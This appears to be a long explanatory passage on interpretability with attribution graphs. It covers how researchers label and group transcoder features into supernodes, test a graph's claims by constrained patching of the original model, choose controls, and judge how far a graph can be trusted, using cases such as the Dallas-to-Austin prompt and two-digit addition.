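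Both scores also count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone understands it. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between what people think a feature represents and what it really represents another major source of error. People's labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1.0 and still mislead a reader who trusts the labels.

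## Labelling features and grouping them

After pruning, the features in a graph are still identified only by number. A researcher has to work out what each one responds to or promotes, then reduce dozens or hundreds of them to an explanation short enough to test.

### What an analyst looks at

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature mainly from texts that activate it. Their interface shows passages from public datasets that activate the feature most strongly, along with weaker examples, and highlights the tokens on which it is active. It also lists the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers most. If the meaning is still unclear, they look at the features it connects to in the graph.

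Features in early layers are usually easy to label because they respond to one word or a few closely related ones. Many features in late layers are also easy to label because they promote a particular next token. Researchers label these "say X". A "say Austin" feature makes the model more likely to output "Austin", while an "Austin" feature responds to mentions of the city. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and an analyst may need all three kinds of evidence to label one.

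*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their work on neuron circuits, helps explain the difficulty. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computed how much each token contributed to a neuron's activation. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers, so a short passage around the highlighted token may omit much of what activates a neuron in a later layer. The list of promoted tokens is less useful for neurons in early layers, whose effects often show up several tokens later. Transcoder features may behave somewhat differently, but they pose the same two problems for an analyst.

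Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also found that even imperfect labels revealed a lot of structure in a graph.

### From features to supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the invented organisation's acronym with "DAG". The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, so "DAG" is a single token and the model has to output all three letters at once.

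Three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to it in different cases and contexts, but all three have positive edges to the same later features. The only thing that matters about them here is that the word starts with D, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit, a supernode. Grouping the other features in the same way gives a short story:

1. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" are active on those words.
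2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. There it activates features for saying each word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A".
3. These features activate others for longer pieces of the acronym, such as "say DA_", and finally "say DAG".
4. "Say DAG" raises the logit of the output. The earlier groups also raise it directly, through attention heads alone.

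Two other groups raise the output. One represents being inside an acronym, and the other represents being on an N at the start of an acronym, which helps explain why the model doesn't repeat the N. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the groups for individual words in the original model, the matching letter groups weakened as the graph predicted.

The simplified diagram doesn't show that "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. The diagram also hides the size of each group ("say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one) and the differences between the three "Digital" features. On a prompt about capitalization, those differences might be the whole explanation.

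Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A feature in a group can also have unrelated meanings. In a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

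The diagram also needs edges between groups. For each feature in the target group, the rule adds up the shares of its input that come from the source group. It then averages these sums over the target group, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside it.

Suppose the target group has two features, P and Q. P gets 60% of its input from the source group and 40% from other groups. Q gets 20% from the source group and 80% from P. P then has a weight of 1.0 and Q a weight of 0.2, so the edge is

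$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2}{1.0 + 0.2} \approx 0.53 .$$

A plain average would give 0.40, which would understate the source group's role because most of Q's input is the target group amplifying its own signal.

### How labels go wrong

Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels exactly in one case, the addition prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. The graph contains several parallel paths. In the path that computes the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum with different degrees of precision, and one of them leads to features for sums near 92. The last digit and the approximate sum together determine the answer, 95.

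There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot each feature's activation for all of them, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature for sums ending in 5 appears as diagonal stripes. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a grid of separate points.

Before making these plots, they had labelled features from ordinary texts alone and made many mistakes. For example, they mislabelled a "6 + 9" feature as "sum ends in 5" because of what came after it in the texts. Both kinds of feature would be active for 36+59, but only a "sum ends in 5" feature would be active for 37+58. The wrong label also leaves a step out of the explanation, so the model seems to go straight from the digits to the sum.

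A short argument shows that the model can't skip this step. The preactivation $h$ of a feature that gets its input directly from the two numbers is a constant plus one contribution from each number, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature that reads directly from digit features adds a contribution from each digit and activates when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active on 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, because the totals for the first two pairs and the last two pairs have the same sum. Neither 1+3 nor 2+4 equals 5, so a general "sum is 5" feature needs an intermediate layer of features for particular pairs. Edges running straight from digit features to a supposed sum feature are a sign that the label is wrong, and an analyst can notice this without any plots.

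The researchers also confused features that respond to rough sizes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the texts. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse in areas such as refusals, where there may be dozens of similar features and nobody can list every possible input.

Labels can also make a feature sound more general than it is. On the twelve "during" prompts, for example, "say during" would have been too broad a label for any single feature, because each may represent a particular kind of context in which the word comes next. Researchers call this feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The general feature might then respond to all U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, and an analyst who labelled it "U.S.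 cities" would wrongly expect it to be active on a prompt about New York.

Supernodes work around feature splitting by grouping the narrow features together. But the active members of a group can differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

### Grouping as a matter of judgement

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by clustering those with similar decoder vectors or similar connections in the graph. None of the methods they tried produced all the kinds of groups they needed, which is unsurprising because the right grouping depends on the claim being made. For example, the three "Digital" features belong together only if the claim is about first letters.

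The researchers did not measure how coherent their groups of features were and left readers to judge. They also chose not to score the simplified diagrams, so a diagram may describe a real mechanism that produces only a small part of the output. A diagram's tidiness doesn't show how much of the output its mechanism produces.

Grouping by hand is also slow. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst.

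### Grouping by fixed rules

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few test prompts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes short sentences about the concepts involved, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records which token activates each feature most in each sentence. The method then uses fixed thresholds to sort the features into four types: features that respond to one word, respond to several related words, respond diffusely to a relation, or promote a particular next word. Features with the same type and name form a group.

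The test prompts can correct a label that looks obvious from the original prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on "is", so an analyst might think it detects that word. On the test prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", usually shortly before "capital", and the program labels it "Say (capital)".

The program put 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B into eight groups. A human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five groups. To compare them, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for another state, boosted the groups for Texas, and checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of 49 states with the program's Texas groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features. People had annotated only the Texas graph, so the program supplied the groups to suppress in both conditions, and the test compares only the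 boosted groups. The human groups had nearly the same effect as the program's with far fewer features.

Results were weaker on some other subjects. Swaps worked for 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but only 42% for products and company founders and 19% for paintings and painters. Swaps with random features never worked more than 8% of the time. A pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the failures came from the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder. They also did not test how much the results depend on the thresholds. The rules rely on a list of English function words that did not carry over well to French.

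### Grouping by language model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to both label and group features. The model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

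They compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and between 81% and 93% for the automatic ones, depending on how many features the program had grouped. In a second test, it had to pick the texts that activated a group's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. The first test favours the program because the program grouped the features by their descriptions. A person may group features because they have similar edges in the graph, which the descriptions would not show.

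The program found a group for the state or country in the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, and suppressing that group in the model lowered the probability of the correct answer. This is a fairly easy case because the program's instructions favour specific place names and protect intermediate reasoning steps, and the language model also receives the prompt and the likely answers.

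Addition was much harder. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. About two-thirds were named after tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and most of the others were general "say a number" groups. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. Their program also ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, which people do use.

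Patel and colleagues also ran the program on Gemma 2 2B's neurons for the 100 capital prompts. It grouped 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. They take this to suggest that many neurons don't match a clean concept, although the neuron graphs were about three times as large and so may have included less important units.

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a larger model rate them, and reviewed the best ten by hand. They found two interesting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text mentions no water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model is planning ahead, since it goes on to name a river. But "North Fork" is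 common in river names, so the features may only reflect the next word. Distinguishing these explanations would require an intervention.

### Comparing human and automatic labels

ADAG automates the same work for neurons but uses more information than the texts that activate them. For each neuron, it computes how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, which largely prevents groups from mixing neurons that push the output in opposite directions. A person still chooses the number of groups.

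Arora and colleagues then compared a human expert with a language model on eight groups that researchers had picked by hand from a Dallas graph. Both saw the same examples and described what activated each group and which outputs it affected. Another language model predicted the real values from the descriptions alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. The expert averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the language model averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison gave the language model an advantage, because Arora and colleagues kept the best of its 20 attempts according to the same score.

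Labels that are good on average can still include bad ones. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on variants of a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice, and it labelled one group of 51 neurons "urgent medication reminders". But they concluded from the group's behaviour that it seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general.

To measure how much analysts differ, several people would have to group the same graph independently, then compare their groups and the explanations they drew from them. Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor the three later papers did this, so it remains unclear how much of a published diagram depends on who drew it.

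## Testing a graph's claims by intervening on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so anything it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher changes the activation of a feature or supernode, injects the changed output into the original model, and checks whether other features and the next token respond as the graph predicts.

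In the worked example, the graph predicts that setting feature A to zero lowers Y from 5 to 1. C loses the 3.0 of input it gets from A, and its other inputs, −1.0 from B and 1.0 from E, cancel, so C becomes inactive. Y then loses 1.0 directly from A and 3.0 from C. If Y fell only to 4 in the original model, the result would support A's direct effect on Y but not the path through C.

### Constrained patching

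A cross-layer feature contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, so the researcher has to decide at which layers to change it. Ameisen and colleagues use a technique they call constrained patching, which covers a range from the feature's own layer to a chosen end layer:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save the MLP outputs and attention patterns, and compute the feature activations.
2. Choose a new activation for the feature, usually a multiple $M$ of the old one. $M = 0$ switches the feature off, and $M = -1$ reverses its sign.
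3. For every layer $\ell$ in the range, adjust the saved MLP output by the change in what the feature contributes there:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}.$$

4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these precomputed values and the attention patterns at their saved ones. The MLPs after the range compute their outputs as usual.
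5. Encode the new activations into features, and compare these features and the logits with those from the first run.

Everything else in the MLP outputs stays the same, including the part the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Fixing the attention patterns makes the test match the graph, but the result then leaves out any effect the change would have had on where the heads attend.

The choice of end layer can determine whether an intervention reveals a real path. Suppose A is at layer 1 and contributes only to layers 1 and 2, and C is at layer 3. If the range ends at layer 2, the MLP at layer 3 responds to the loss of A, and Y should fall to 1. If the range ends at layer 3, that MLP's output keeps its saved value, which includes the 3.0 that C stands for, and Y falls only to 4. C still appears inactive in step 5 because its input has changed, but that change doesn't reach Y.

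Adding a multiple of the decoder vector at every layer while the model runs is simpler than constrained patching, but it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units of some signal to the output of layer 2 and 2 more to the output of layer 3. In the original model, the MLP at layer 3 may produce its 2 units only because it detects the 2 from layer 2. Doubling the feature should give 4 units from each layer. But adding 2 at layer 2 makes the MLP at layer 3 produce 4, and adding another 2 there raises its output to 6. Over many layers, the excess can become large. Constrained patching avoids this because no MLP inside the range responds to the change.

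Each feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes to only one layer, so the problem doesn't arise for a single feature. In their image model, Mazur and colleagues use the transcoder to compute the output of the one MLP that contains the changed feature. The rest of the model runs normally, including the many blocks that their graphs don't cover, and they judge the effect on the finished image.

Cross-layer transcoders also allow iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to the change. In the example, it would switch C off and bring Y down to 1 even with a range that ends at layer 3. However, the transcoder would compute this response, not the original MLP, so it would be weak evidence about the original model. Errors can also accumulate because iterative patching encodes and decodes the features repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore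 prefer constrained patching for checking edges.

A range that ends too early omits the feature's contributions to later layers, and one that ends too late blocks the responses the researcher wants to see. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act on the output mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are at layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further. For each group in the main acronym results, they used the end layer that reduced the output logit most.

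### Which results are informative

Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to come true. The edge from A to C is the effect of A's decoder vectors on C's encoder vector through fixed attention patterns, and constrained patching changes exactly those contributions. Lindsey and colleagues say the prediction and the result are guaranteed to agree for direct effects on features before the end layer. So if suppressing the "Digital" group weakens "say D_", that is little evidence for the graph.

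Effects after the end layer are informative because the original model's own MLPs respond there. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways these responses can contradict the graph. Mechanisms that the graph missed may overwhelm a direct effect, or an effect that takes several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model. In the worked example, C's fall from 3 to 0 is nearly automatic, while Y's fall to 1 rather than 4 tests the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and free of these artifacts.

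A graph also predicts what an intervention should leave unchanged. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path to "basketball" starts from Jordan's name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the output and a smaller effect on the features of the other path, as expected for parallel paths.

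The addition prompt 36+59 gave a similar result. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the path that computes the last digit of the sum, but left the approximate sum of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Adding the remaining digit to itself would account for the 8, since 9+9 is 18, but not for the 91 that the model answered when they suppressed the features for 9, since 6+6 is 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The graph predicted that the two paths could be disrupted separately, but not which wrong digit would result.

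### The Dallas case

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one path goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" and another goes from "capital" to "say a capital". Both lead to a group of features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They then suppressed each group by setting its features to negative multiples of their original activations:

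- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model answered with other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features was almost certain to weaken the "Texas" features. The changes in the output are better evidence, because without "Dallas" the model still named a capital but could no longer pick out the right one.

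Swapping Texas for California tests the middle step more directly, and it made the model answer "Sacramento". If the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

The swap does not show how much each path contributes on the ordinary prompt. It leaves the "Dallas" features active, so the shortcut presumably still favours "Austin", and the "California" features have to outweigh it. Suppressing the "Dallas" features doesn't separate the paths either, because both start from them.

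Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that are not U.S. states, which changed the answer too, though some needed larger activations. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit the prompt uses. A less favourable explanation for the changed answers is that strongly activating a place's features might directly make the model more likely to name its capital, whatever the model was doing before. Testing this would require making the same swap on a prompt that doesn't ask for a capital and checking whether the capital's name still appears.

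Others can now run similar experiments on open models without writing code. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced that Neuronpedia's graph interface supports interventions.

### Why features have to go below zero

Removing a feature by setting it to zero often changes the output very little. Ameisen and colleagues usually had to set features to negative multiples of their activations, and when they added features, they often used activations well above the usual range. They describe their choice of strengths as ad hoc. Their explanation for needing such strong interventions is that the features may play the role the graph gives them, but intervening on them captures only part of the mechanism.

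Suppose the model represents "Texas" with a total strength of 10, and the features in the supernode account for 6. The other 4 comes from features outside the supernode and from the transcoder's errors. Setting the supernode to zero leaves 4, which may be enough for the model to answer "Austin". Setting it to −4, or about −0.7 times its original value, cancels the signal. Constrained patching leaves a similar remainder, because it does not change what the features contribute to layers after the end layer. Features that were inactive before the intervention may also switch on and compensate.

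Feature groups also differ in strength. In the acronym graph, the single "say _A" feature acts mainly through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at −1 barely changed the output, but suppressing it at −5 did change the output.

Large negative factors can make a minor contributor look important. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution once, −1 removes it twice and −5 removes it six times, so if a feature adds 0.3 to a logit on the original prompt, −5 can lower the logit by 1.8. Thresholds can also keep the effect from growing in proportion to the intervention. In the worked example, setting A to −2 reduces Y to 0, only 1 lower than when A is switched off, because C is already inactive and can't go lower. An effect at −5 therefore shows that the group can influence the output, but not how much it did so on the original prompt.

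Results at several intervention strengths are more useful than a result at one. An effect that grows steadily from strength 0 is better evidence than one that appears suddenly at −5, which may only mean that the intervention pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches. The attribution method in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also uses a range of strengths. It traces how steering spreads through autoencoder features by integrating the gradient over all strengths from zero to the one used. The computation required does not depend on the number of features.

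### Missing controls

Most interventions in the 2025 papers are compared with the unchanged model. That comparison shows whether the output changed, but not whether an equally large change to another group of features would have had the same effect. This matters because the researchers also searched for strong effects. If they try every possible end layer and report the one with the largest effect, even a group with no real role will probably seem to have one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is very coarse. They usually perturbed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effects, and used the layer with the largest effect, although the graph makes much finer predictions.

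Lindsey and colleagues included a useful control in one of their experiments. Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a couplet with "rabbit", and the graph suggested that the model already represented this word as a possible ending at the line break before the second line. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", repeating this at each token in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. They used the same strength at every token, so the size of the intervention alone can't explain the effect.

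Work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, offers other controls that would suit attribution graphs:

- **Choosing settings on separate data.** *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) selects layers and strength on validation data before the main evaluation, so that the search can't inflate the result.
- **Reversing the sign.** The same paper repeats one of its interventions at the same places and size but in the opposite direction. For a graph, boosting a group should have roughly the opposite effect to suppressing it.
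- **Random changes of equal size.** It also averages over five random directions with the same length as the real one.
- **Staying near natural activations.** *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tries strengths from 0.5 to 4 times the typical activation of its features and chooses one on training data. It also compares its selected features with random ones drawn with ten different seeds.
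- **Measuring side effects.** *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests autoencoder features in a toy model, compares the change in the intended feature with the average change in all the others.

The last paper also reports that its first steering code always pushed features in the positive direction, even when the matched direction pointed the opposite way. This bug is easy to introduce and would make a correct feature look wrong, so it is worth checking for when injecting features from another prompt.

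Birardi and Paulo used random features as a control in their state swaps, and these never changed the answer to the target capital. This supports the two-step account more strongly than one successful swap would, although searching for the best strength still makes the success rates somewhat optimistic.

Selection can also happen earlier, when researchers decide which graphs to follow up. Mazur and colleagues looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. Lindsey and colleagues likewise tried to choose their cases before running interventions. This keeps failed interventions in the sample, but the chosen cases are still the ones whose graphs were easiest to understand.

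### Testing against an edited fact

Graphs are hard to test partly because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made part of the answer known by changing a fact in the model. They used MEMIT, which rewrites a fact through small changes to the MLP weights of several layers, to make Gemma 2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They computed graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder. Features that appear only after the edit are candidate "Rome" features, and those that disappear are candidate "Paris" features.

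Many nodes changed for reasons largely unrelated to the edited fact. Across 500 edits, 94% of the nodes in the second graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, whose facts the edit should not have changed, and kept only nodes whose change was larger than 99% of those changes. This left 14% as appearing and 3% as disappearing.

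They then tested the selected features by constrained patching in the unedited model. Activating the "Rome" features should raise the "Rome" logit, and suppressing the "Paris" features should lower the "Paris" logit. They tried several strengths and end layers on 24 edits. They also compared the selected features with sets of the same size chosen at random, by activation, or by influence in the ordinary graph. The selected features moved the logits substantially more than the random and activation-based sets did.

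The comparison with influence was closer. The table gives the change in the target logit, relative to the average logit, when they patched the top 5% of nodes together:

| Test | Nodes included | Features selected by the edit | Features ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the new answer | All changed nodes | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raising the new answer | Only nodes above the noise level | 8.16 | 4.94 |
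| Lowering the old answer | All changed nodes | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lowering the old answer | Only nodes above the noise level | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Editing the model helped to find features that could produce a new answer. A single ordinary graph was as good or better for finding features that suppress the existing answer, which is some evidence that influence is a good guide to which nodes matter. The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret, because each set's result comes from the combination of strength and end layer that worked best for that set. A drop of 10 in a logit already reduces a token's odds by a factor of about 22,000, so drops of 25 to 42 are far more than it takes to remove an answer. They are therefore weak evidence of how much the features contributed at their normal activations.

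Single features rarely had much effect. Friedman and Song call the results of these tests optimistic bounds because they read each node at its best strength. They had only eight edits to pool, so they treat the comparison as descriptive.

The edit also reduces the accuracy of the transcoder, which was trained on the unedited model. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited facts but barely changed on prompts about other facts. The second graph is therefore least complete on the prompts the researchers need it for. Training the transcoder further on the edited model recovered very little of the lost score.

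Even so, many of the features Friedman and Song found made sense. After the Eiffel Tower edit, a feature active on "Louvre Museum in Paris" and one related to the French Revolution disappeared, while features for Italy, Roman mythology and the papacy appeared. But one feature with no clear meaning turned up in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated facts, at the position and in the layers where MEMIT makes its changes. They suspect it reflects the editing method rather than any fact, and their software counts how often each feature recurs so users can discount such cases.

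## Judging how far a graph can be trusted

An intervention tests only one claim from one graph, so researchers also need to know how much to believe a graph before testing it, and how much to believe the parts that nobody tests. They have compared the replacement model's answers with the original model's, compared how the two models respond to the same change, and estimated how often a graph is useful. A good result on one of these doesn't imply a good result on another.

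### Whether the replacement model gives the same answer

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model from their largest cross-layer transcoder and ran it without adding the errors back, with the attention heads recomputing their patterns. Its top token matched the 18-layer model's on 50% of the test prompts. This share rose with the number of features and was lower for per-layer transcoders.

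The prompts were short passages from a public text collection. One ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next token is "coupled". The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the obvious ones. The share would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The test is also strict because an error at one layer can disrupt the computation in every later layer.

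Other published figures are higher but hard to compare. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a token accuracy of 59% for a smaller cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small. The 98.7% in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* comes from prompts written for that paper's own tasks, with 50 for each stage. The choice of prompts probably accounts for much of the difference, so the measure is most useful for comparing two transcoders on the same model and prompts.

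The 50% measures how much the features can do on their own, not the chance that a graph is wrong. Graphs come from the local replacement model, which always gives the original model's answer because it includes the errors. A researcher can test the features on a particular prompt by running the replacement model without the errors. If it gives the same answer, the features are enough to produce that answer. If it doesn't, the error nodes or the frozen attention patterns supply something essential. Neither result shows whether the features take the same steps as the MLPs they replace.

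### Whether the two models respond alike to the same change

To test the steps, Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for 20 prompts and switched off every feature in them, one at a time, in the original model, using constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They measured how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value, and compared this with the switched-off feature's influence on it in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

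Some of this agreement is automatic, because constrained patching nearly guarantees that direct effects match the graph. The comparison also ignores signs, so if the graph showed one feature lowering another, the prediction would count as a success even if the feature raised it. A rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right. However, the original model can compensate when a feature is removed, and a correlation of 0.72 means this did not happen often enough to erase the agreement.

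A second experiment tested the local replacement model as a whole. The researchers made the same change at one token position in this model and in the original model, with attention patterns frozen in both. They subtracted each model's normal activations from its changed ones to see how the change had spread. One layer later, the differences in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

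If the error is measured relative to the size of the original model's response, predicting no response would give an error of 1. When the predicted and actual responses have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error can't be below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever their lengths. An error of 0.4 therefore suggests that, after one layer, the local replacement model gets the size of the response about right and most of the error comes from the direction.

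The agreement gets much worse over several layers, as the direction drifts gradually and the errors in size become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, because normalization in the original model would rescale a growing change. Per-layer transcoders had about the same agreement in direction. The transcoders with the most features matched the original model's next token most often, but were slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size.

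A graph is more reliable about effects one or two layers away than about effects across half the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their case studies. One likely explanation is that those experiments checked only the direction of the effects, which can be right even when the predicted sizes are badly wrong. So the claim that "Texas" features help produce "Austin" has better support than any estimate of how much they contribute.

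### What the one-quarter figure measures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying. The estimate also covers only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one transcoder with 30 million features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This figure measures neither how often the graphs are correct nor how much of the model's computation they explain. A graph can seem satisfying but be wrong because a feature was mislabelled. It can also be correct but useless, for example when the interesting step is where the heads attend, which the graph does not explain. Even in the successful cases, the paper says, its discoveries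 capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The failures are also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. When a prompt yields no satisfying graph, the cause could likewise be a gap in the method or a computation that has no short description.

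The figure is mainly useful for planning. Someone who wants to understand one particular output may well find that the graph doesn't help, and someone who can choose among prompts should compute several graphs.

### Exact at one point, approximate elsewhere

An edge describes cause and effect in the local replacement model. Changing a feature slightly in that model changes each later preactivation by exactly the amount the weights imply. This no longer holds once a feature crosses its threshold, as the worked example shows.

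In the example, each unit of A adds 0.5 to Y directly and 1.5 through C. With the error node's contribution, the graph implies that $Y = 2A + 1$. The table compares this line with what happens in the local replacement model:

| Activation of A | Y according to the line | Y in the local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (on the prompt) | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 |

The graph's linear prediction is exact until A falls to zero, where C becomes inactive. Below zero, A affects Y only through its direct edge, so at A = −2 the graph overstates the drop in Y by 3. Researchers usually intervene in this range, since they often set features to negative values. A real graph has thousands of thresholds, and a large change will cross many of them.

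*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests a remedy on graphs between TopK autoencoders. The remedy uses the graph to predict how each later feature's score changes, then selects the strongest features again. This predicted the activations after an intervention far better. The same correction works in the example, where moving A from 2 to −2 lowers the preactivation of C by 6, from 3 to −3. This is below C's threshold, so C is set to zero, which gives the correct value of 0 for Y. The remedy requires a predicted change for every later feature, including those that were inactive on the prompt. The paper leaves open whether better predictions of activations also lead to more faithful circuits.

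The local replacement model can also be wrong about small changes that cross no threshold. Adding the errors back guarantees that its outputs match the original model's at the starting point, but not that its slopes do. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both, so calling the local replacement model a Taylor approximation is somewhat generous. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and a transcoder has learned $2x$. At $x = 3$, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error node adds 3. At $x = 3.1$, the MLP outputs 9.61, but the transcoder plus the fixed error gives only 9.2. The replacement therefore responds only a third as strongly to a small change. The cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer indicates that real transcoders have this problem to some degree.

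*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, an animal that researchers study in place of the one they care about. Findings carry over only as far as the two are alike. The paper argues that the Dallas intervention is still informative because the features came from the transcoder but the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, the predicted effects would tend not to appear. The test is only partly independent of the transcoder, because the injected vectors also come from it.

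### How equal outputs can hide different mechanisms

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. It is an informal note by an Anthropic researcher, who describes the results as very preliminary. The original model is a single layer that returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using one ReLU for the positive part and one for the negative part. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units.

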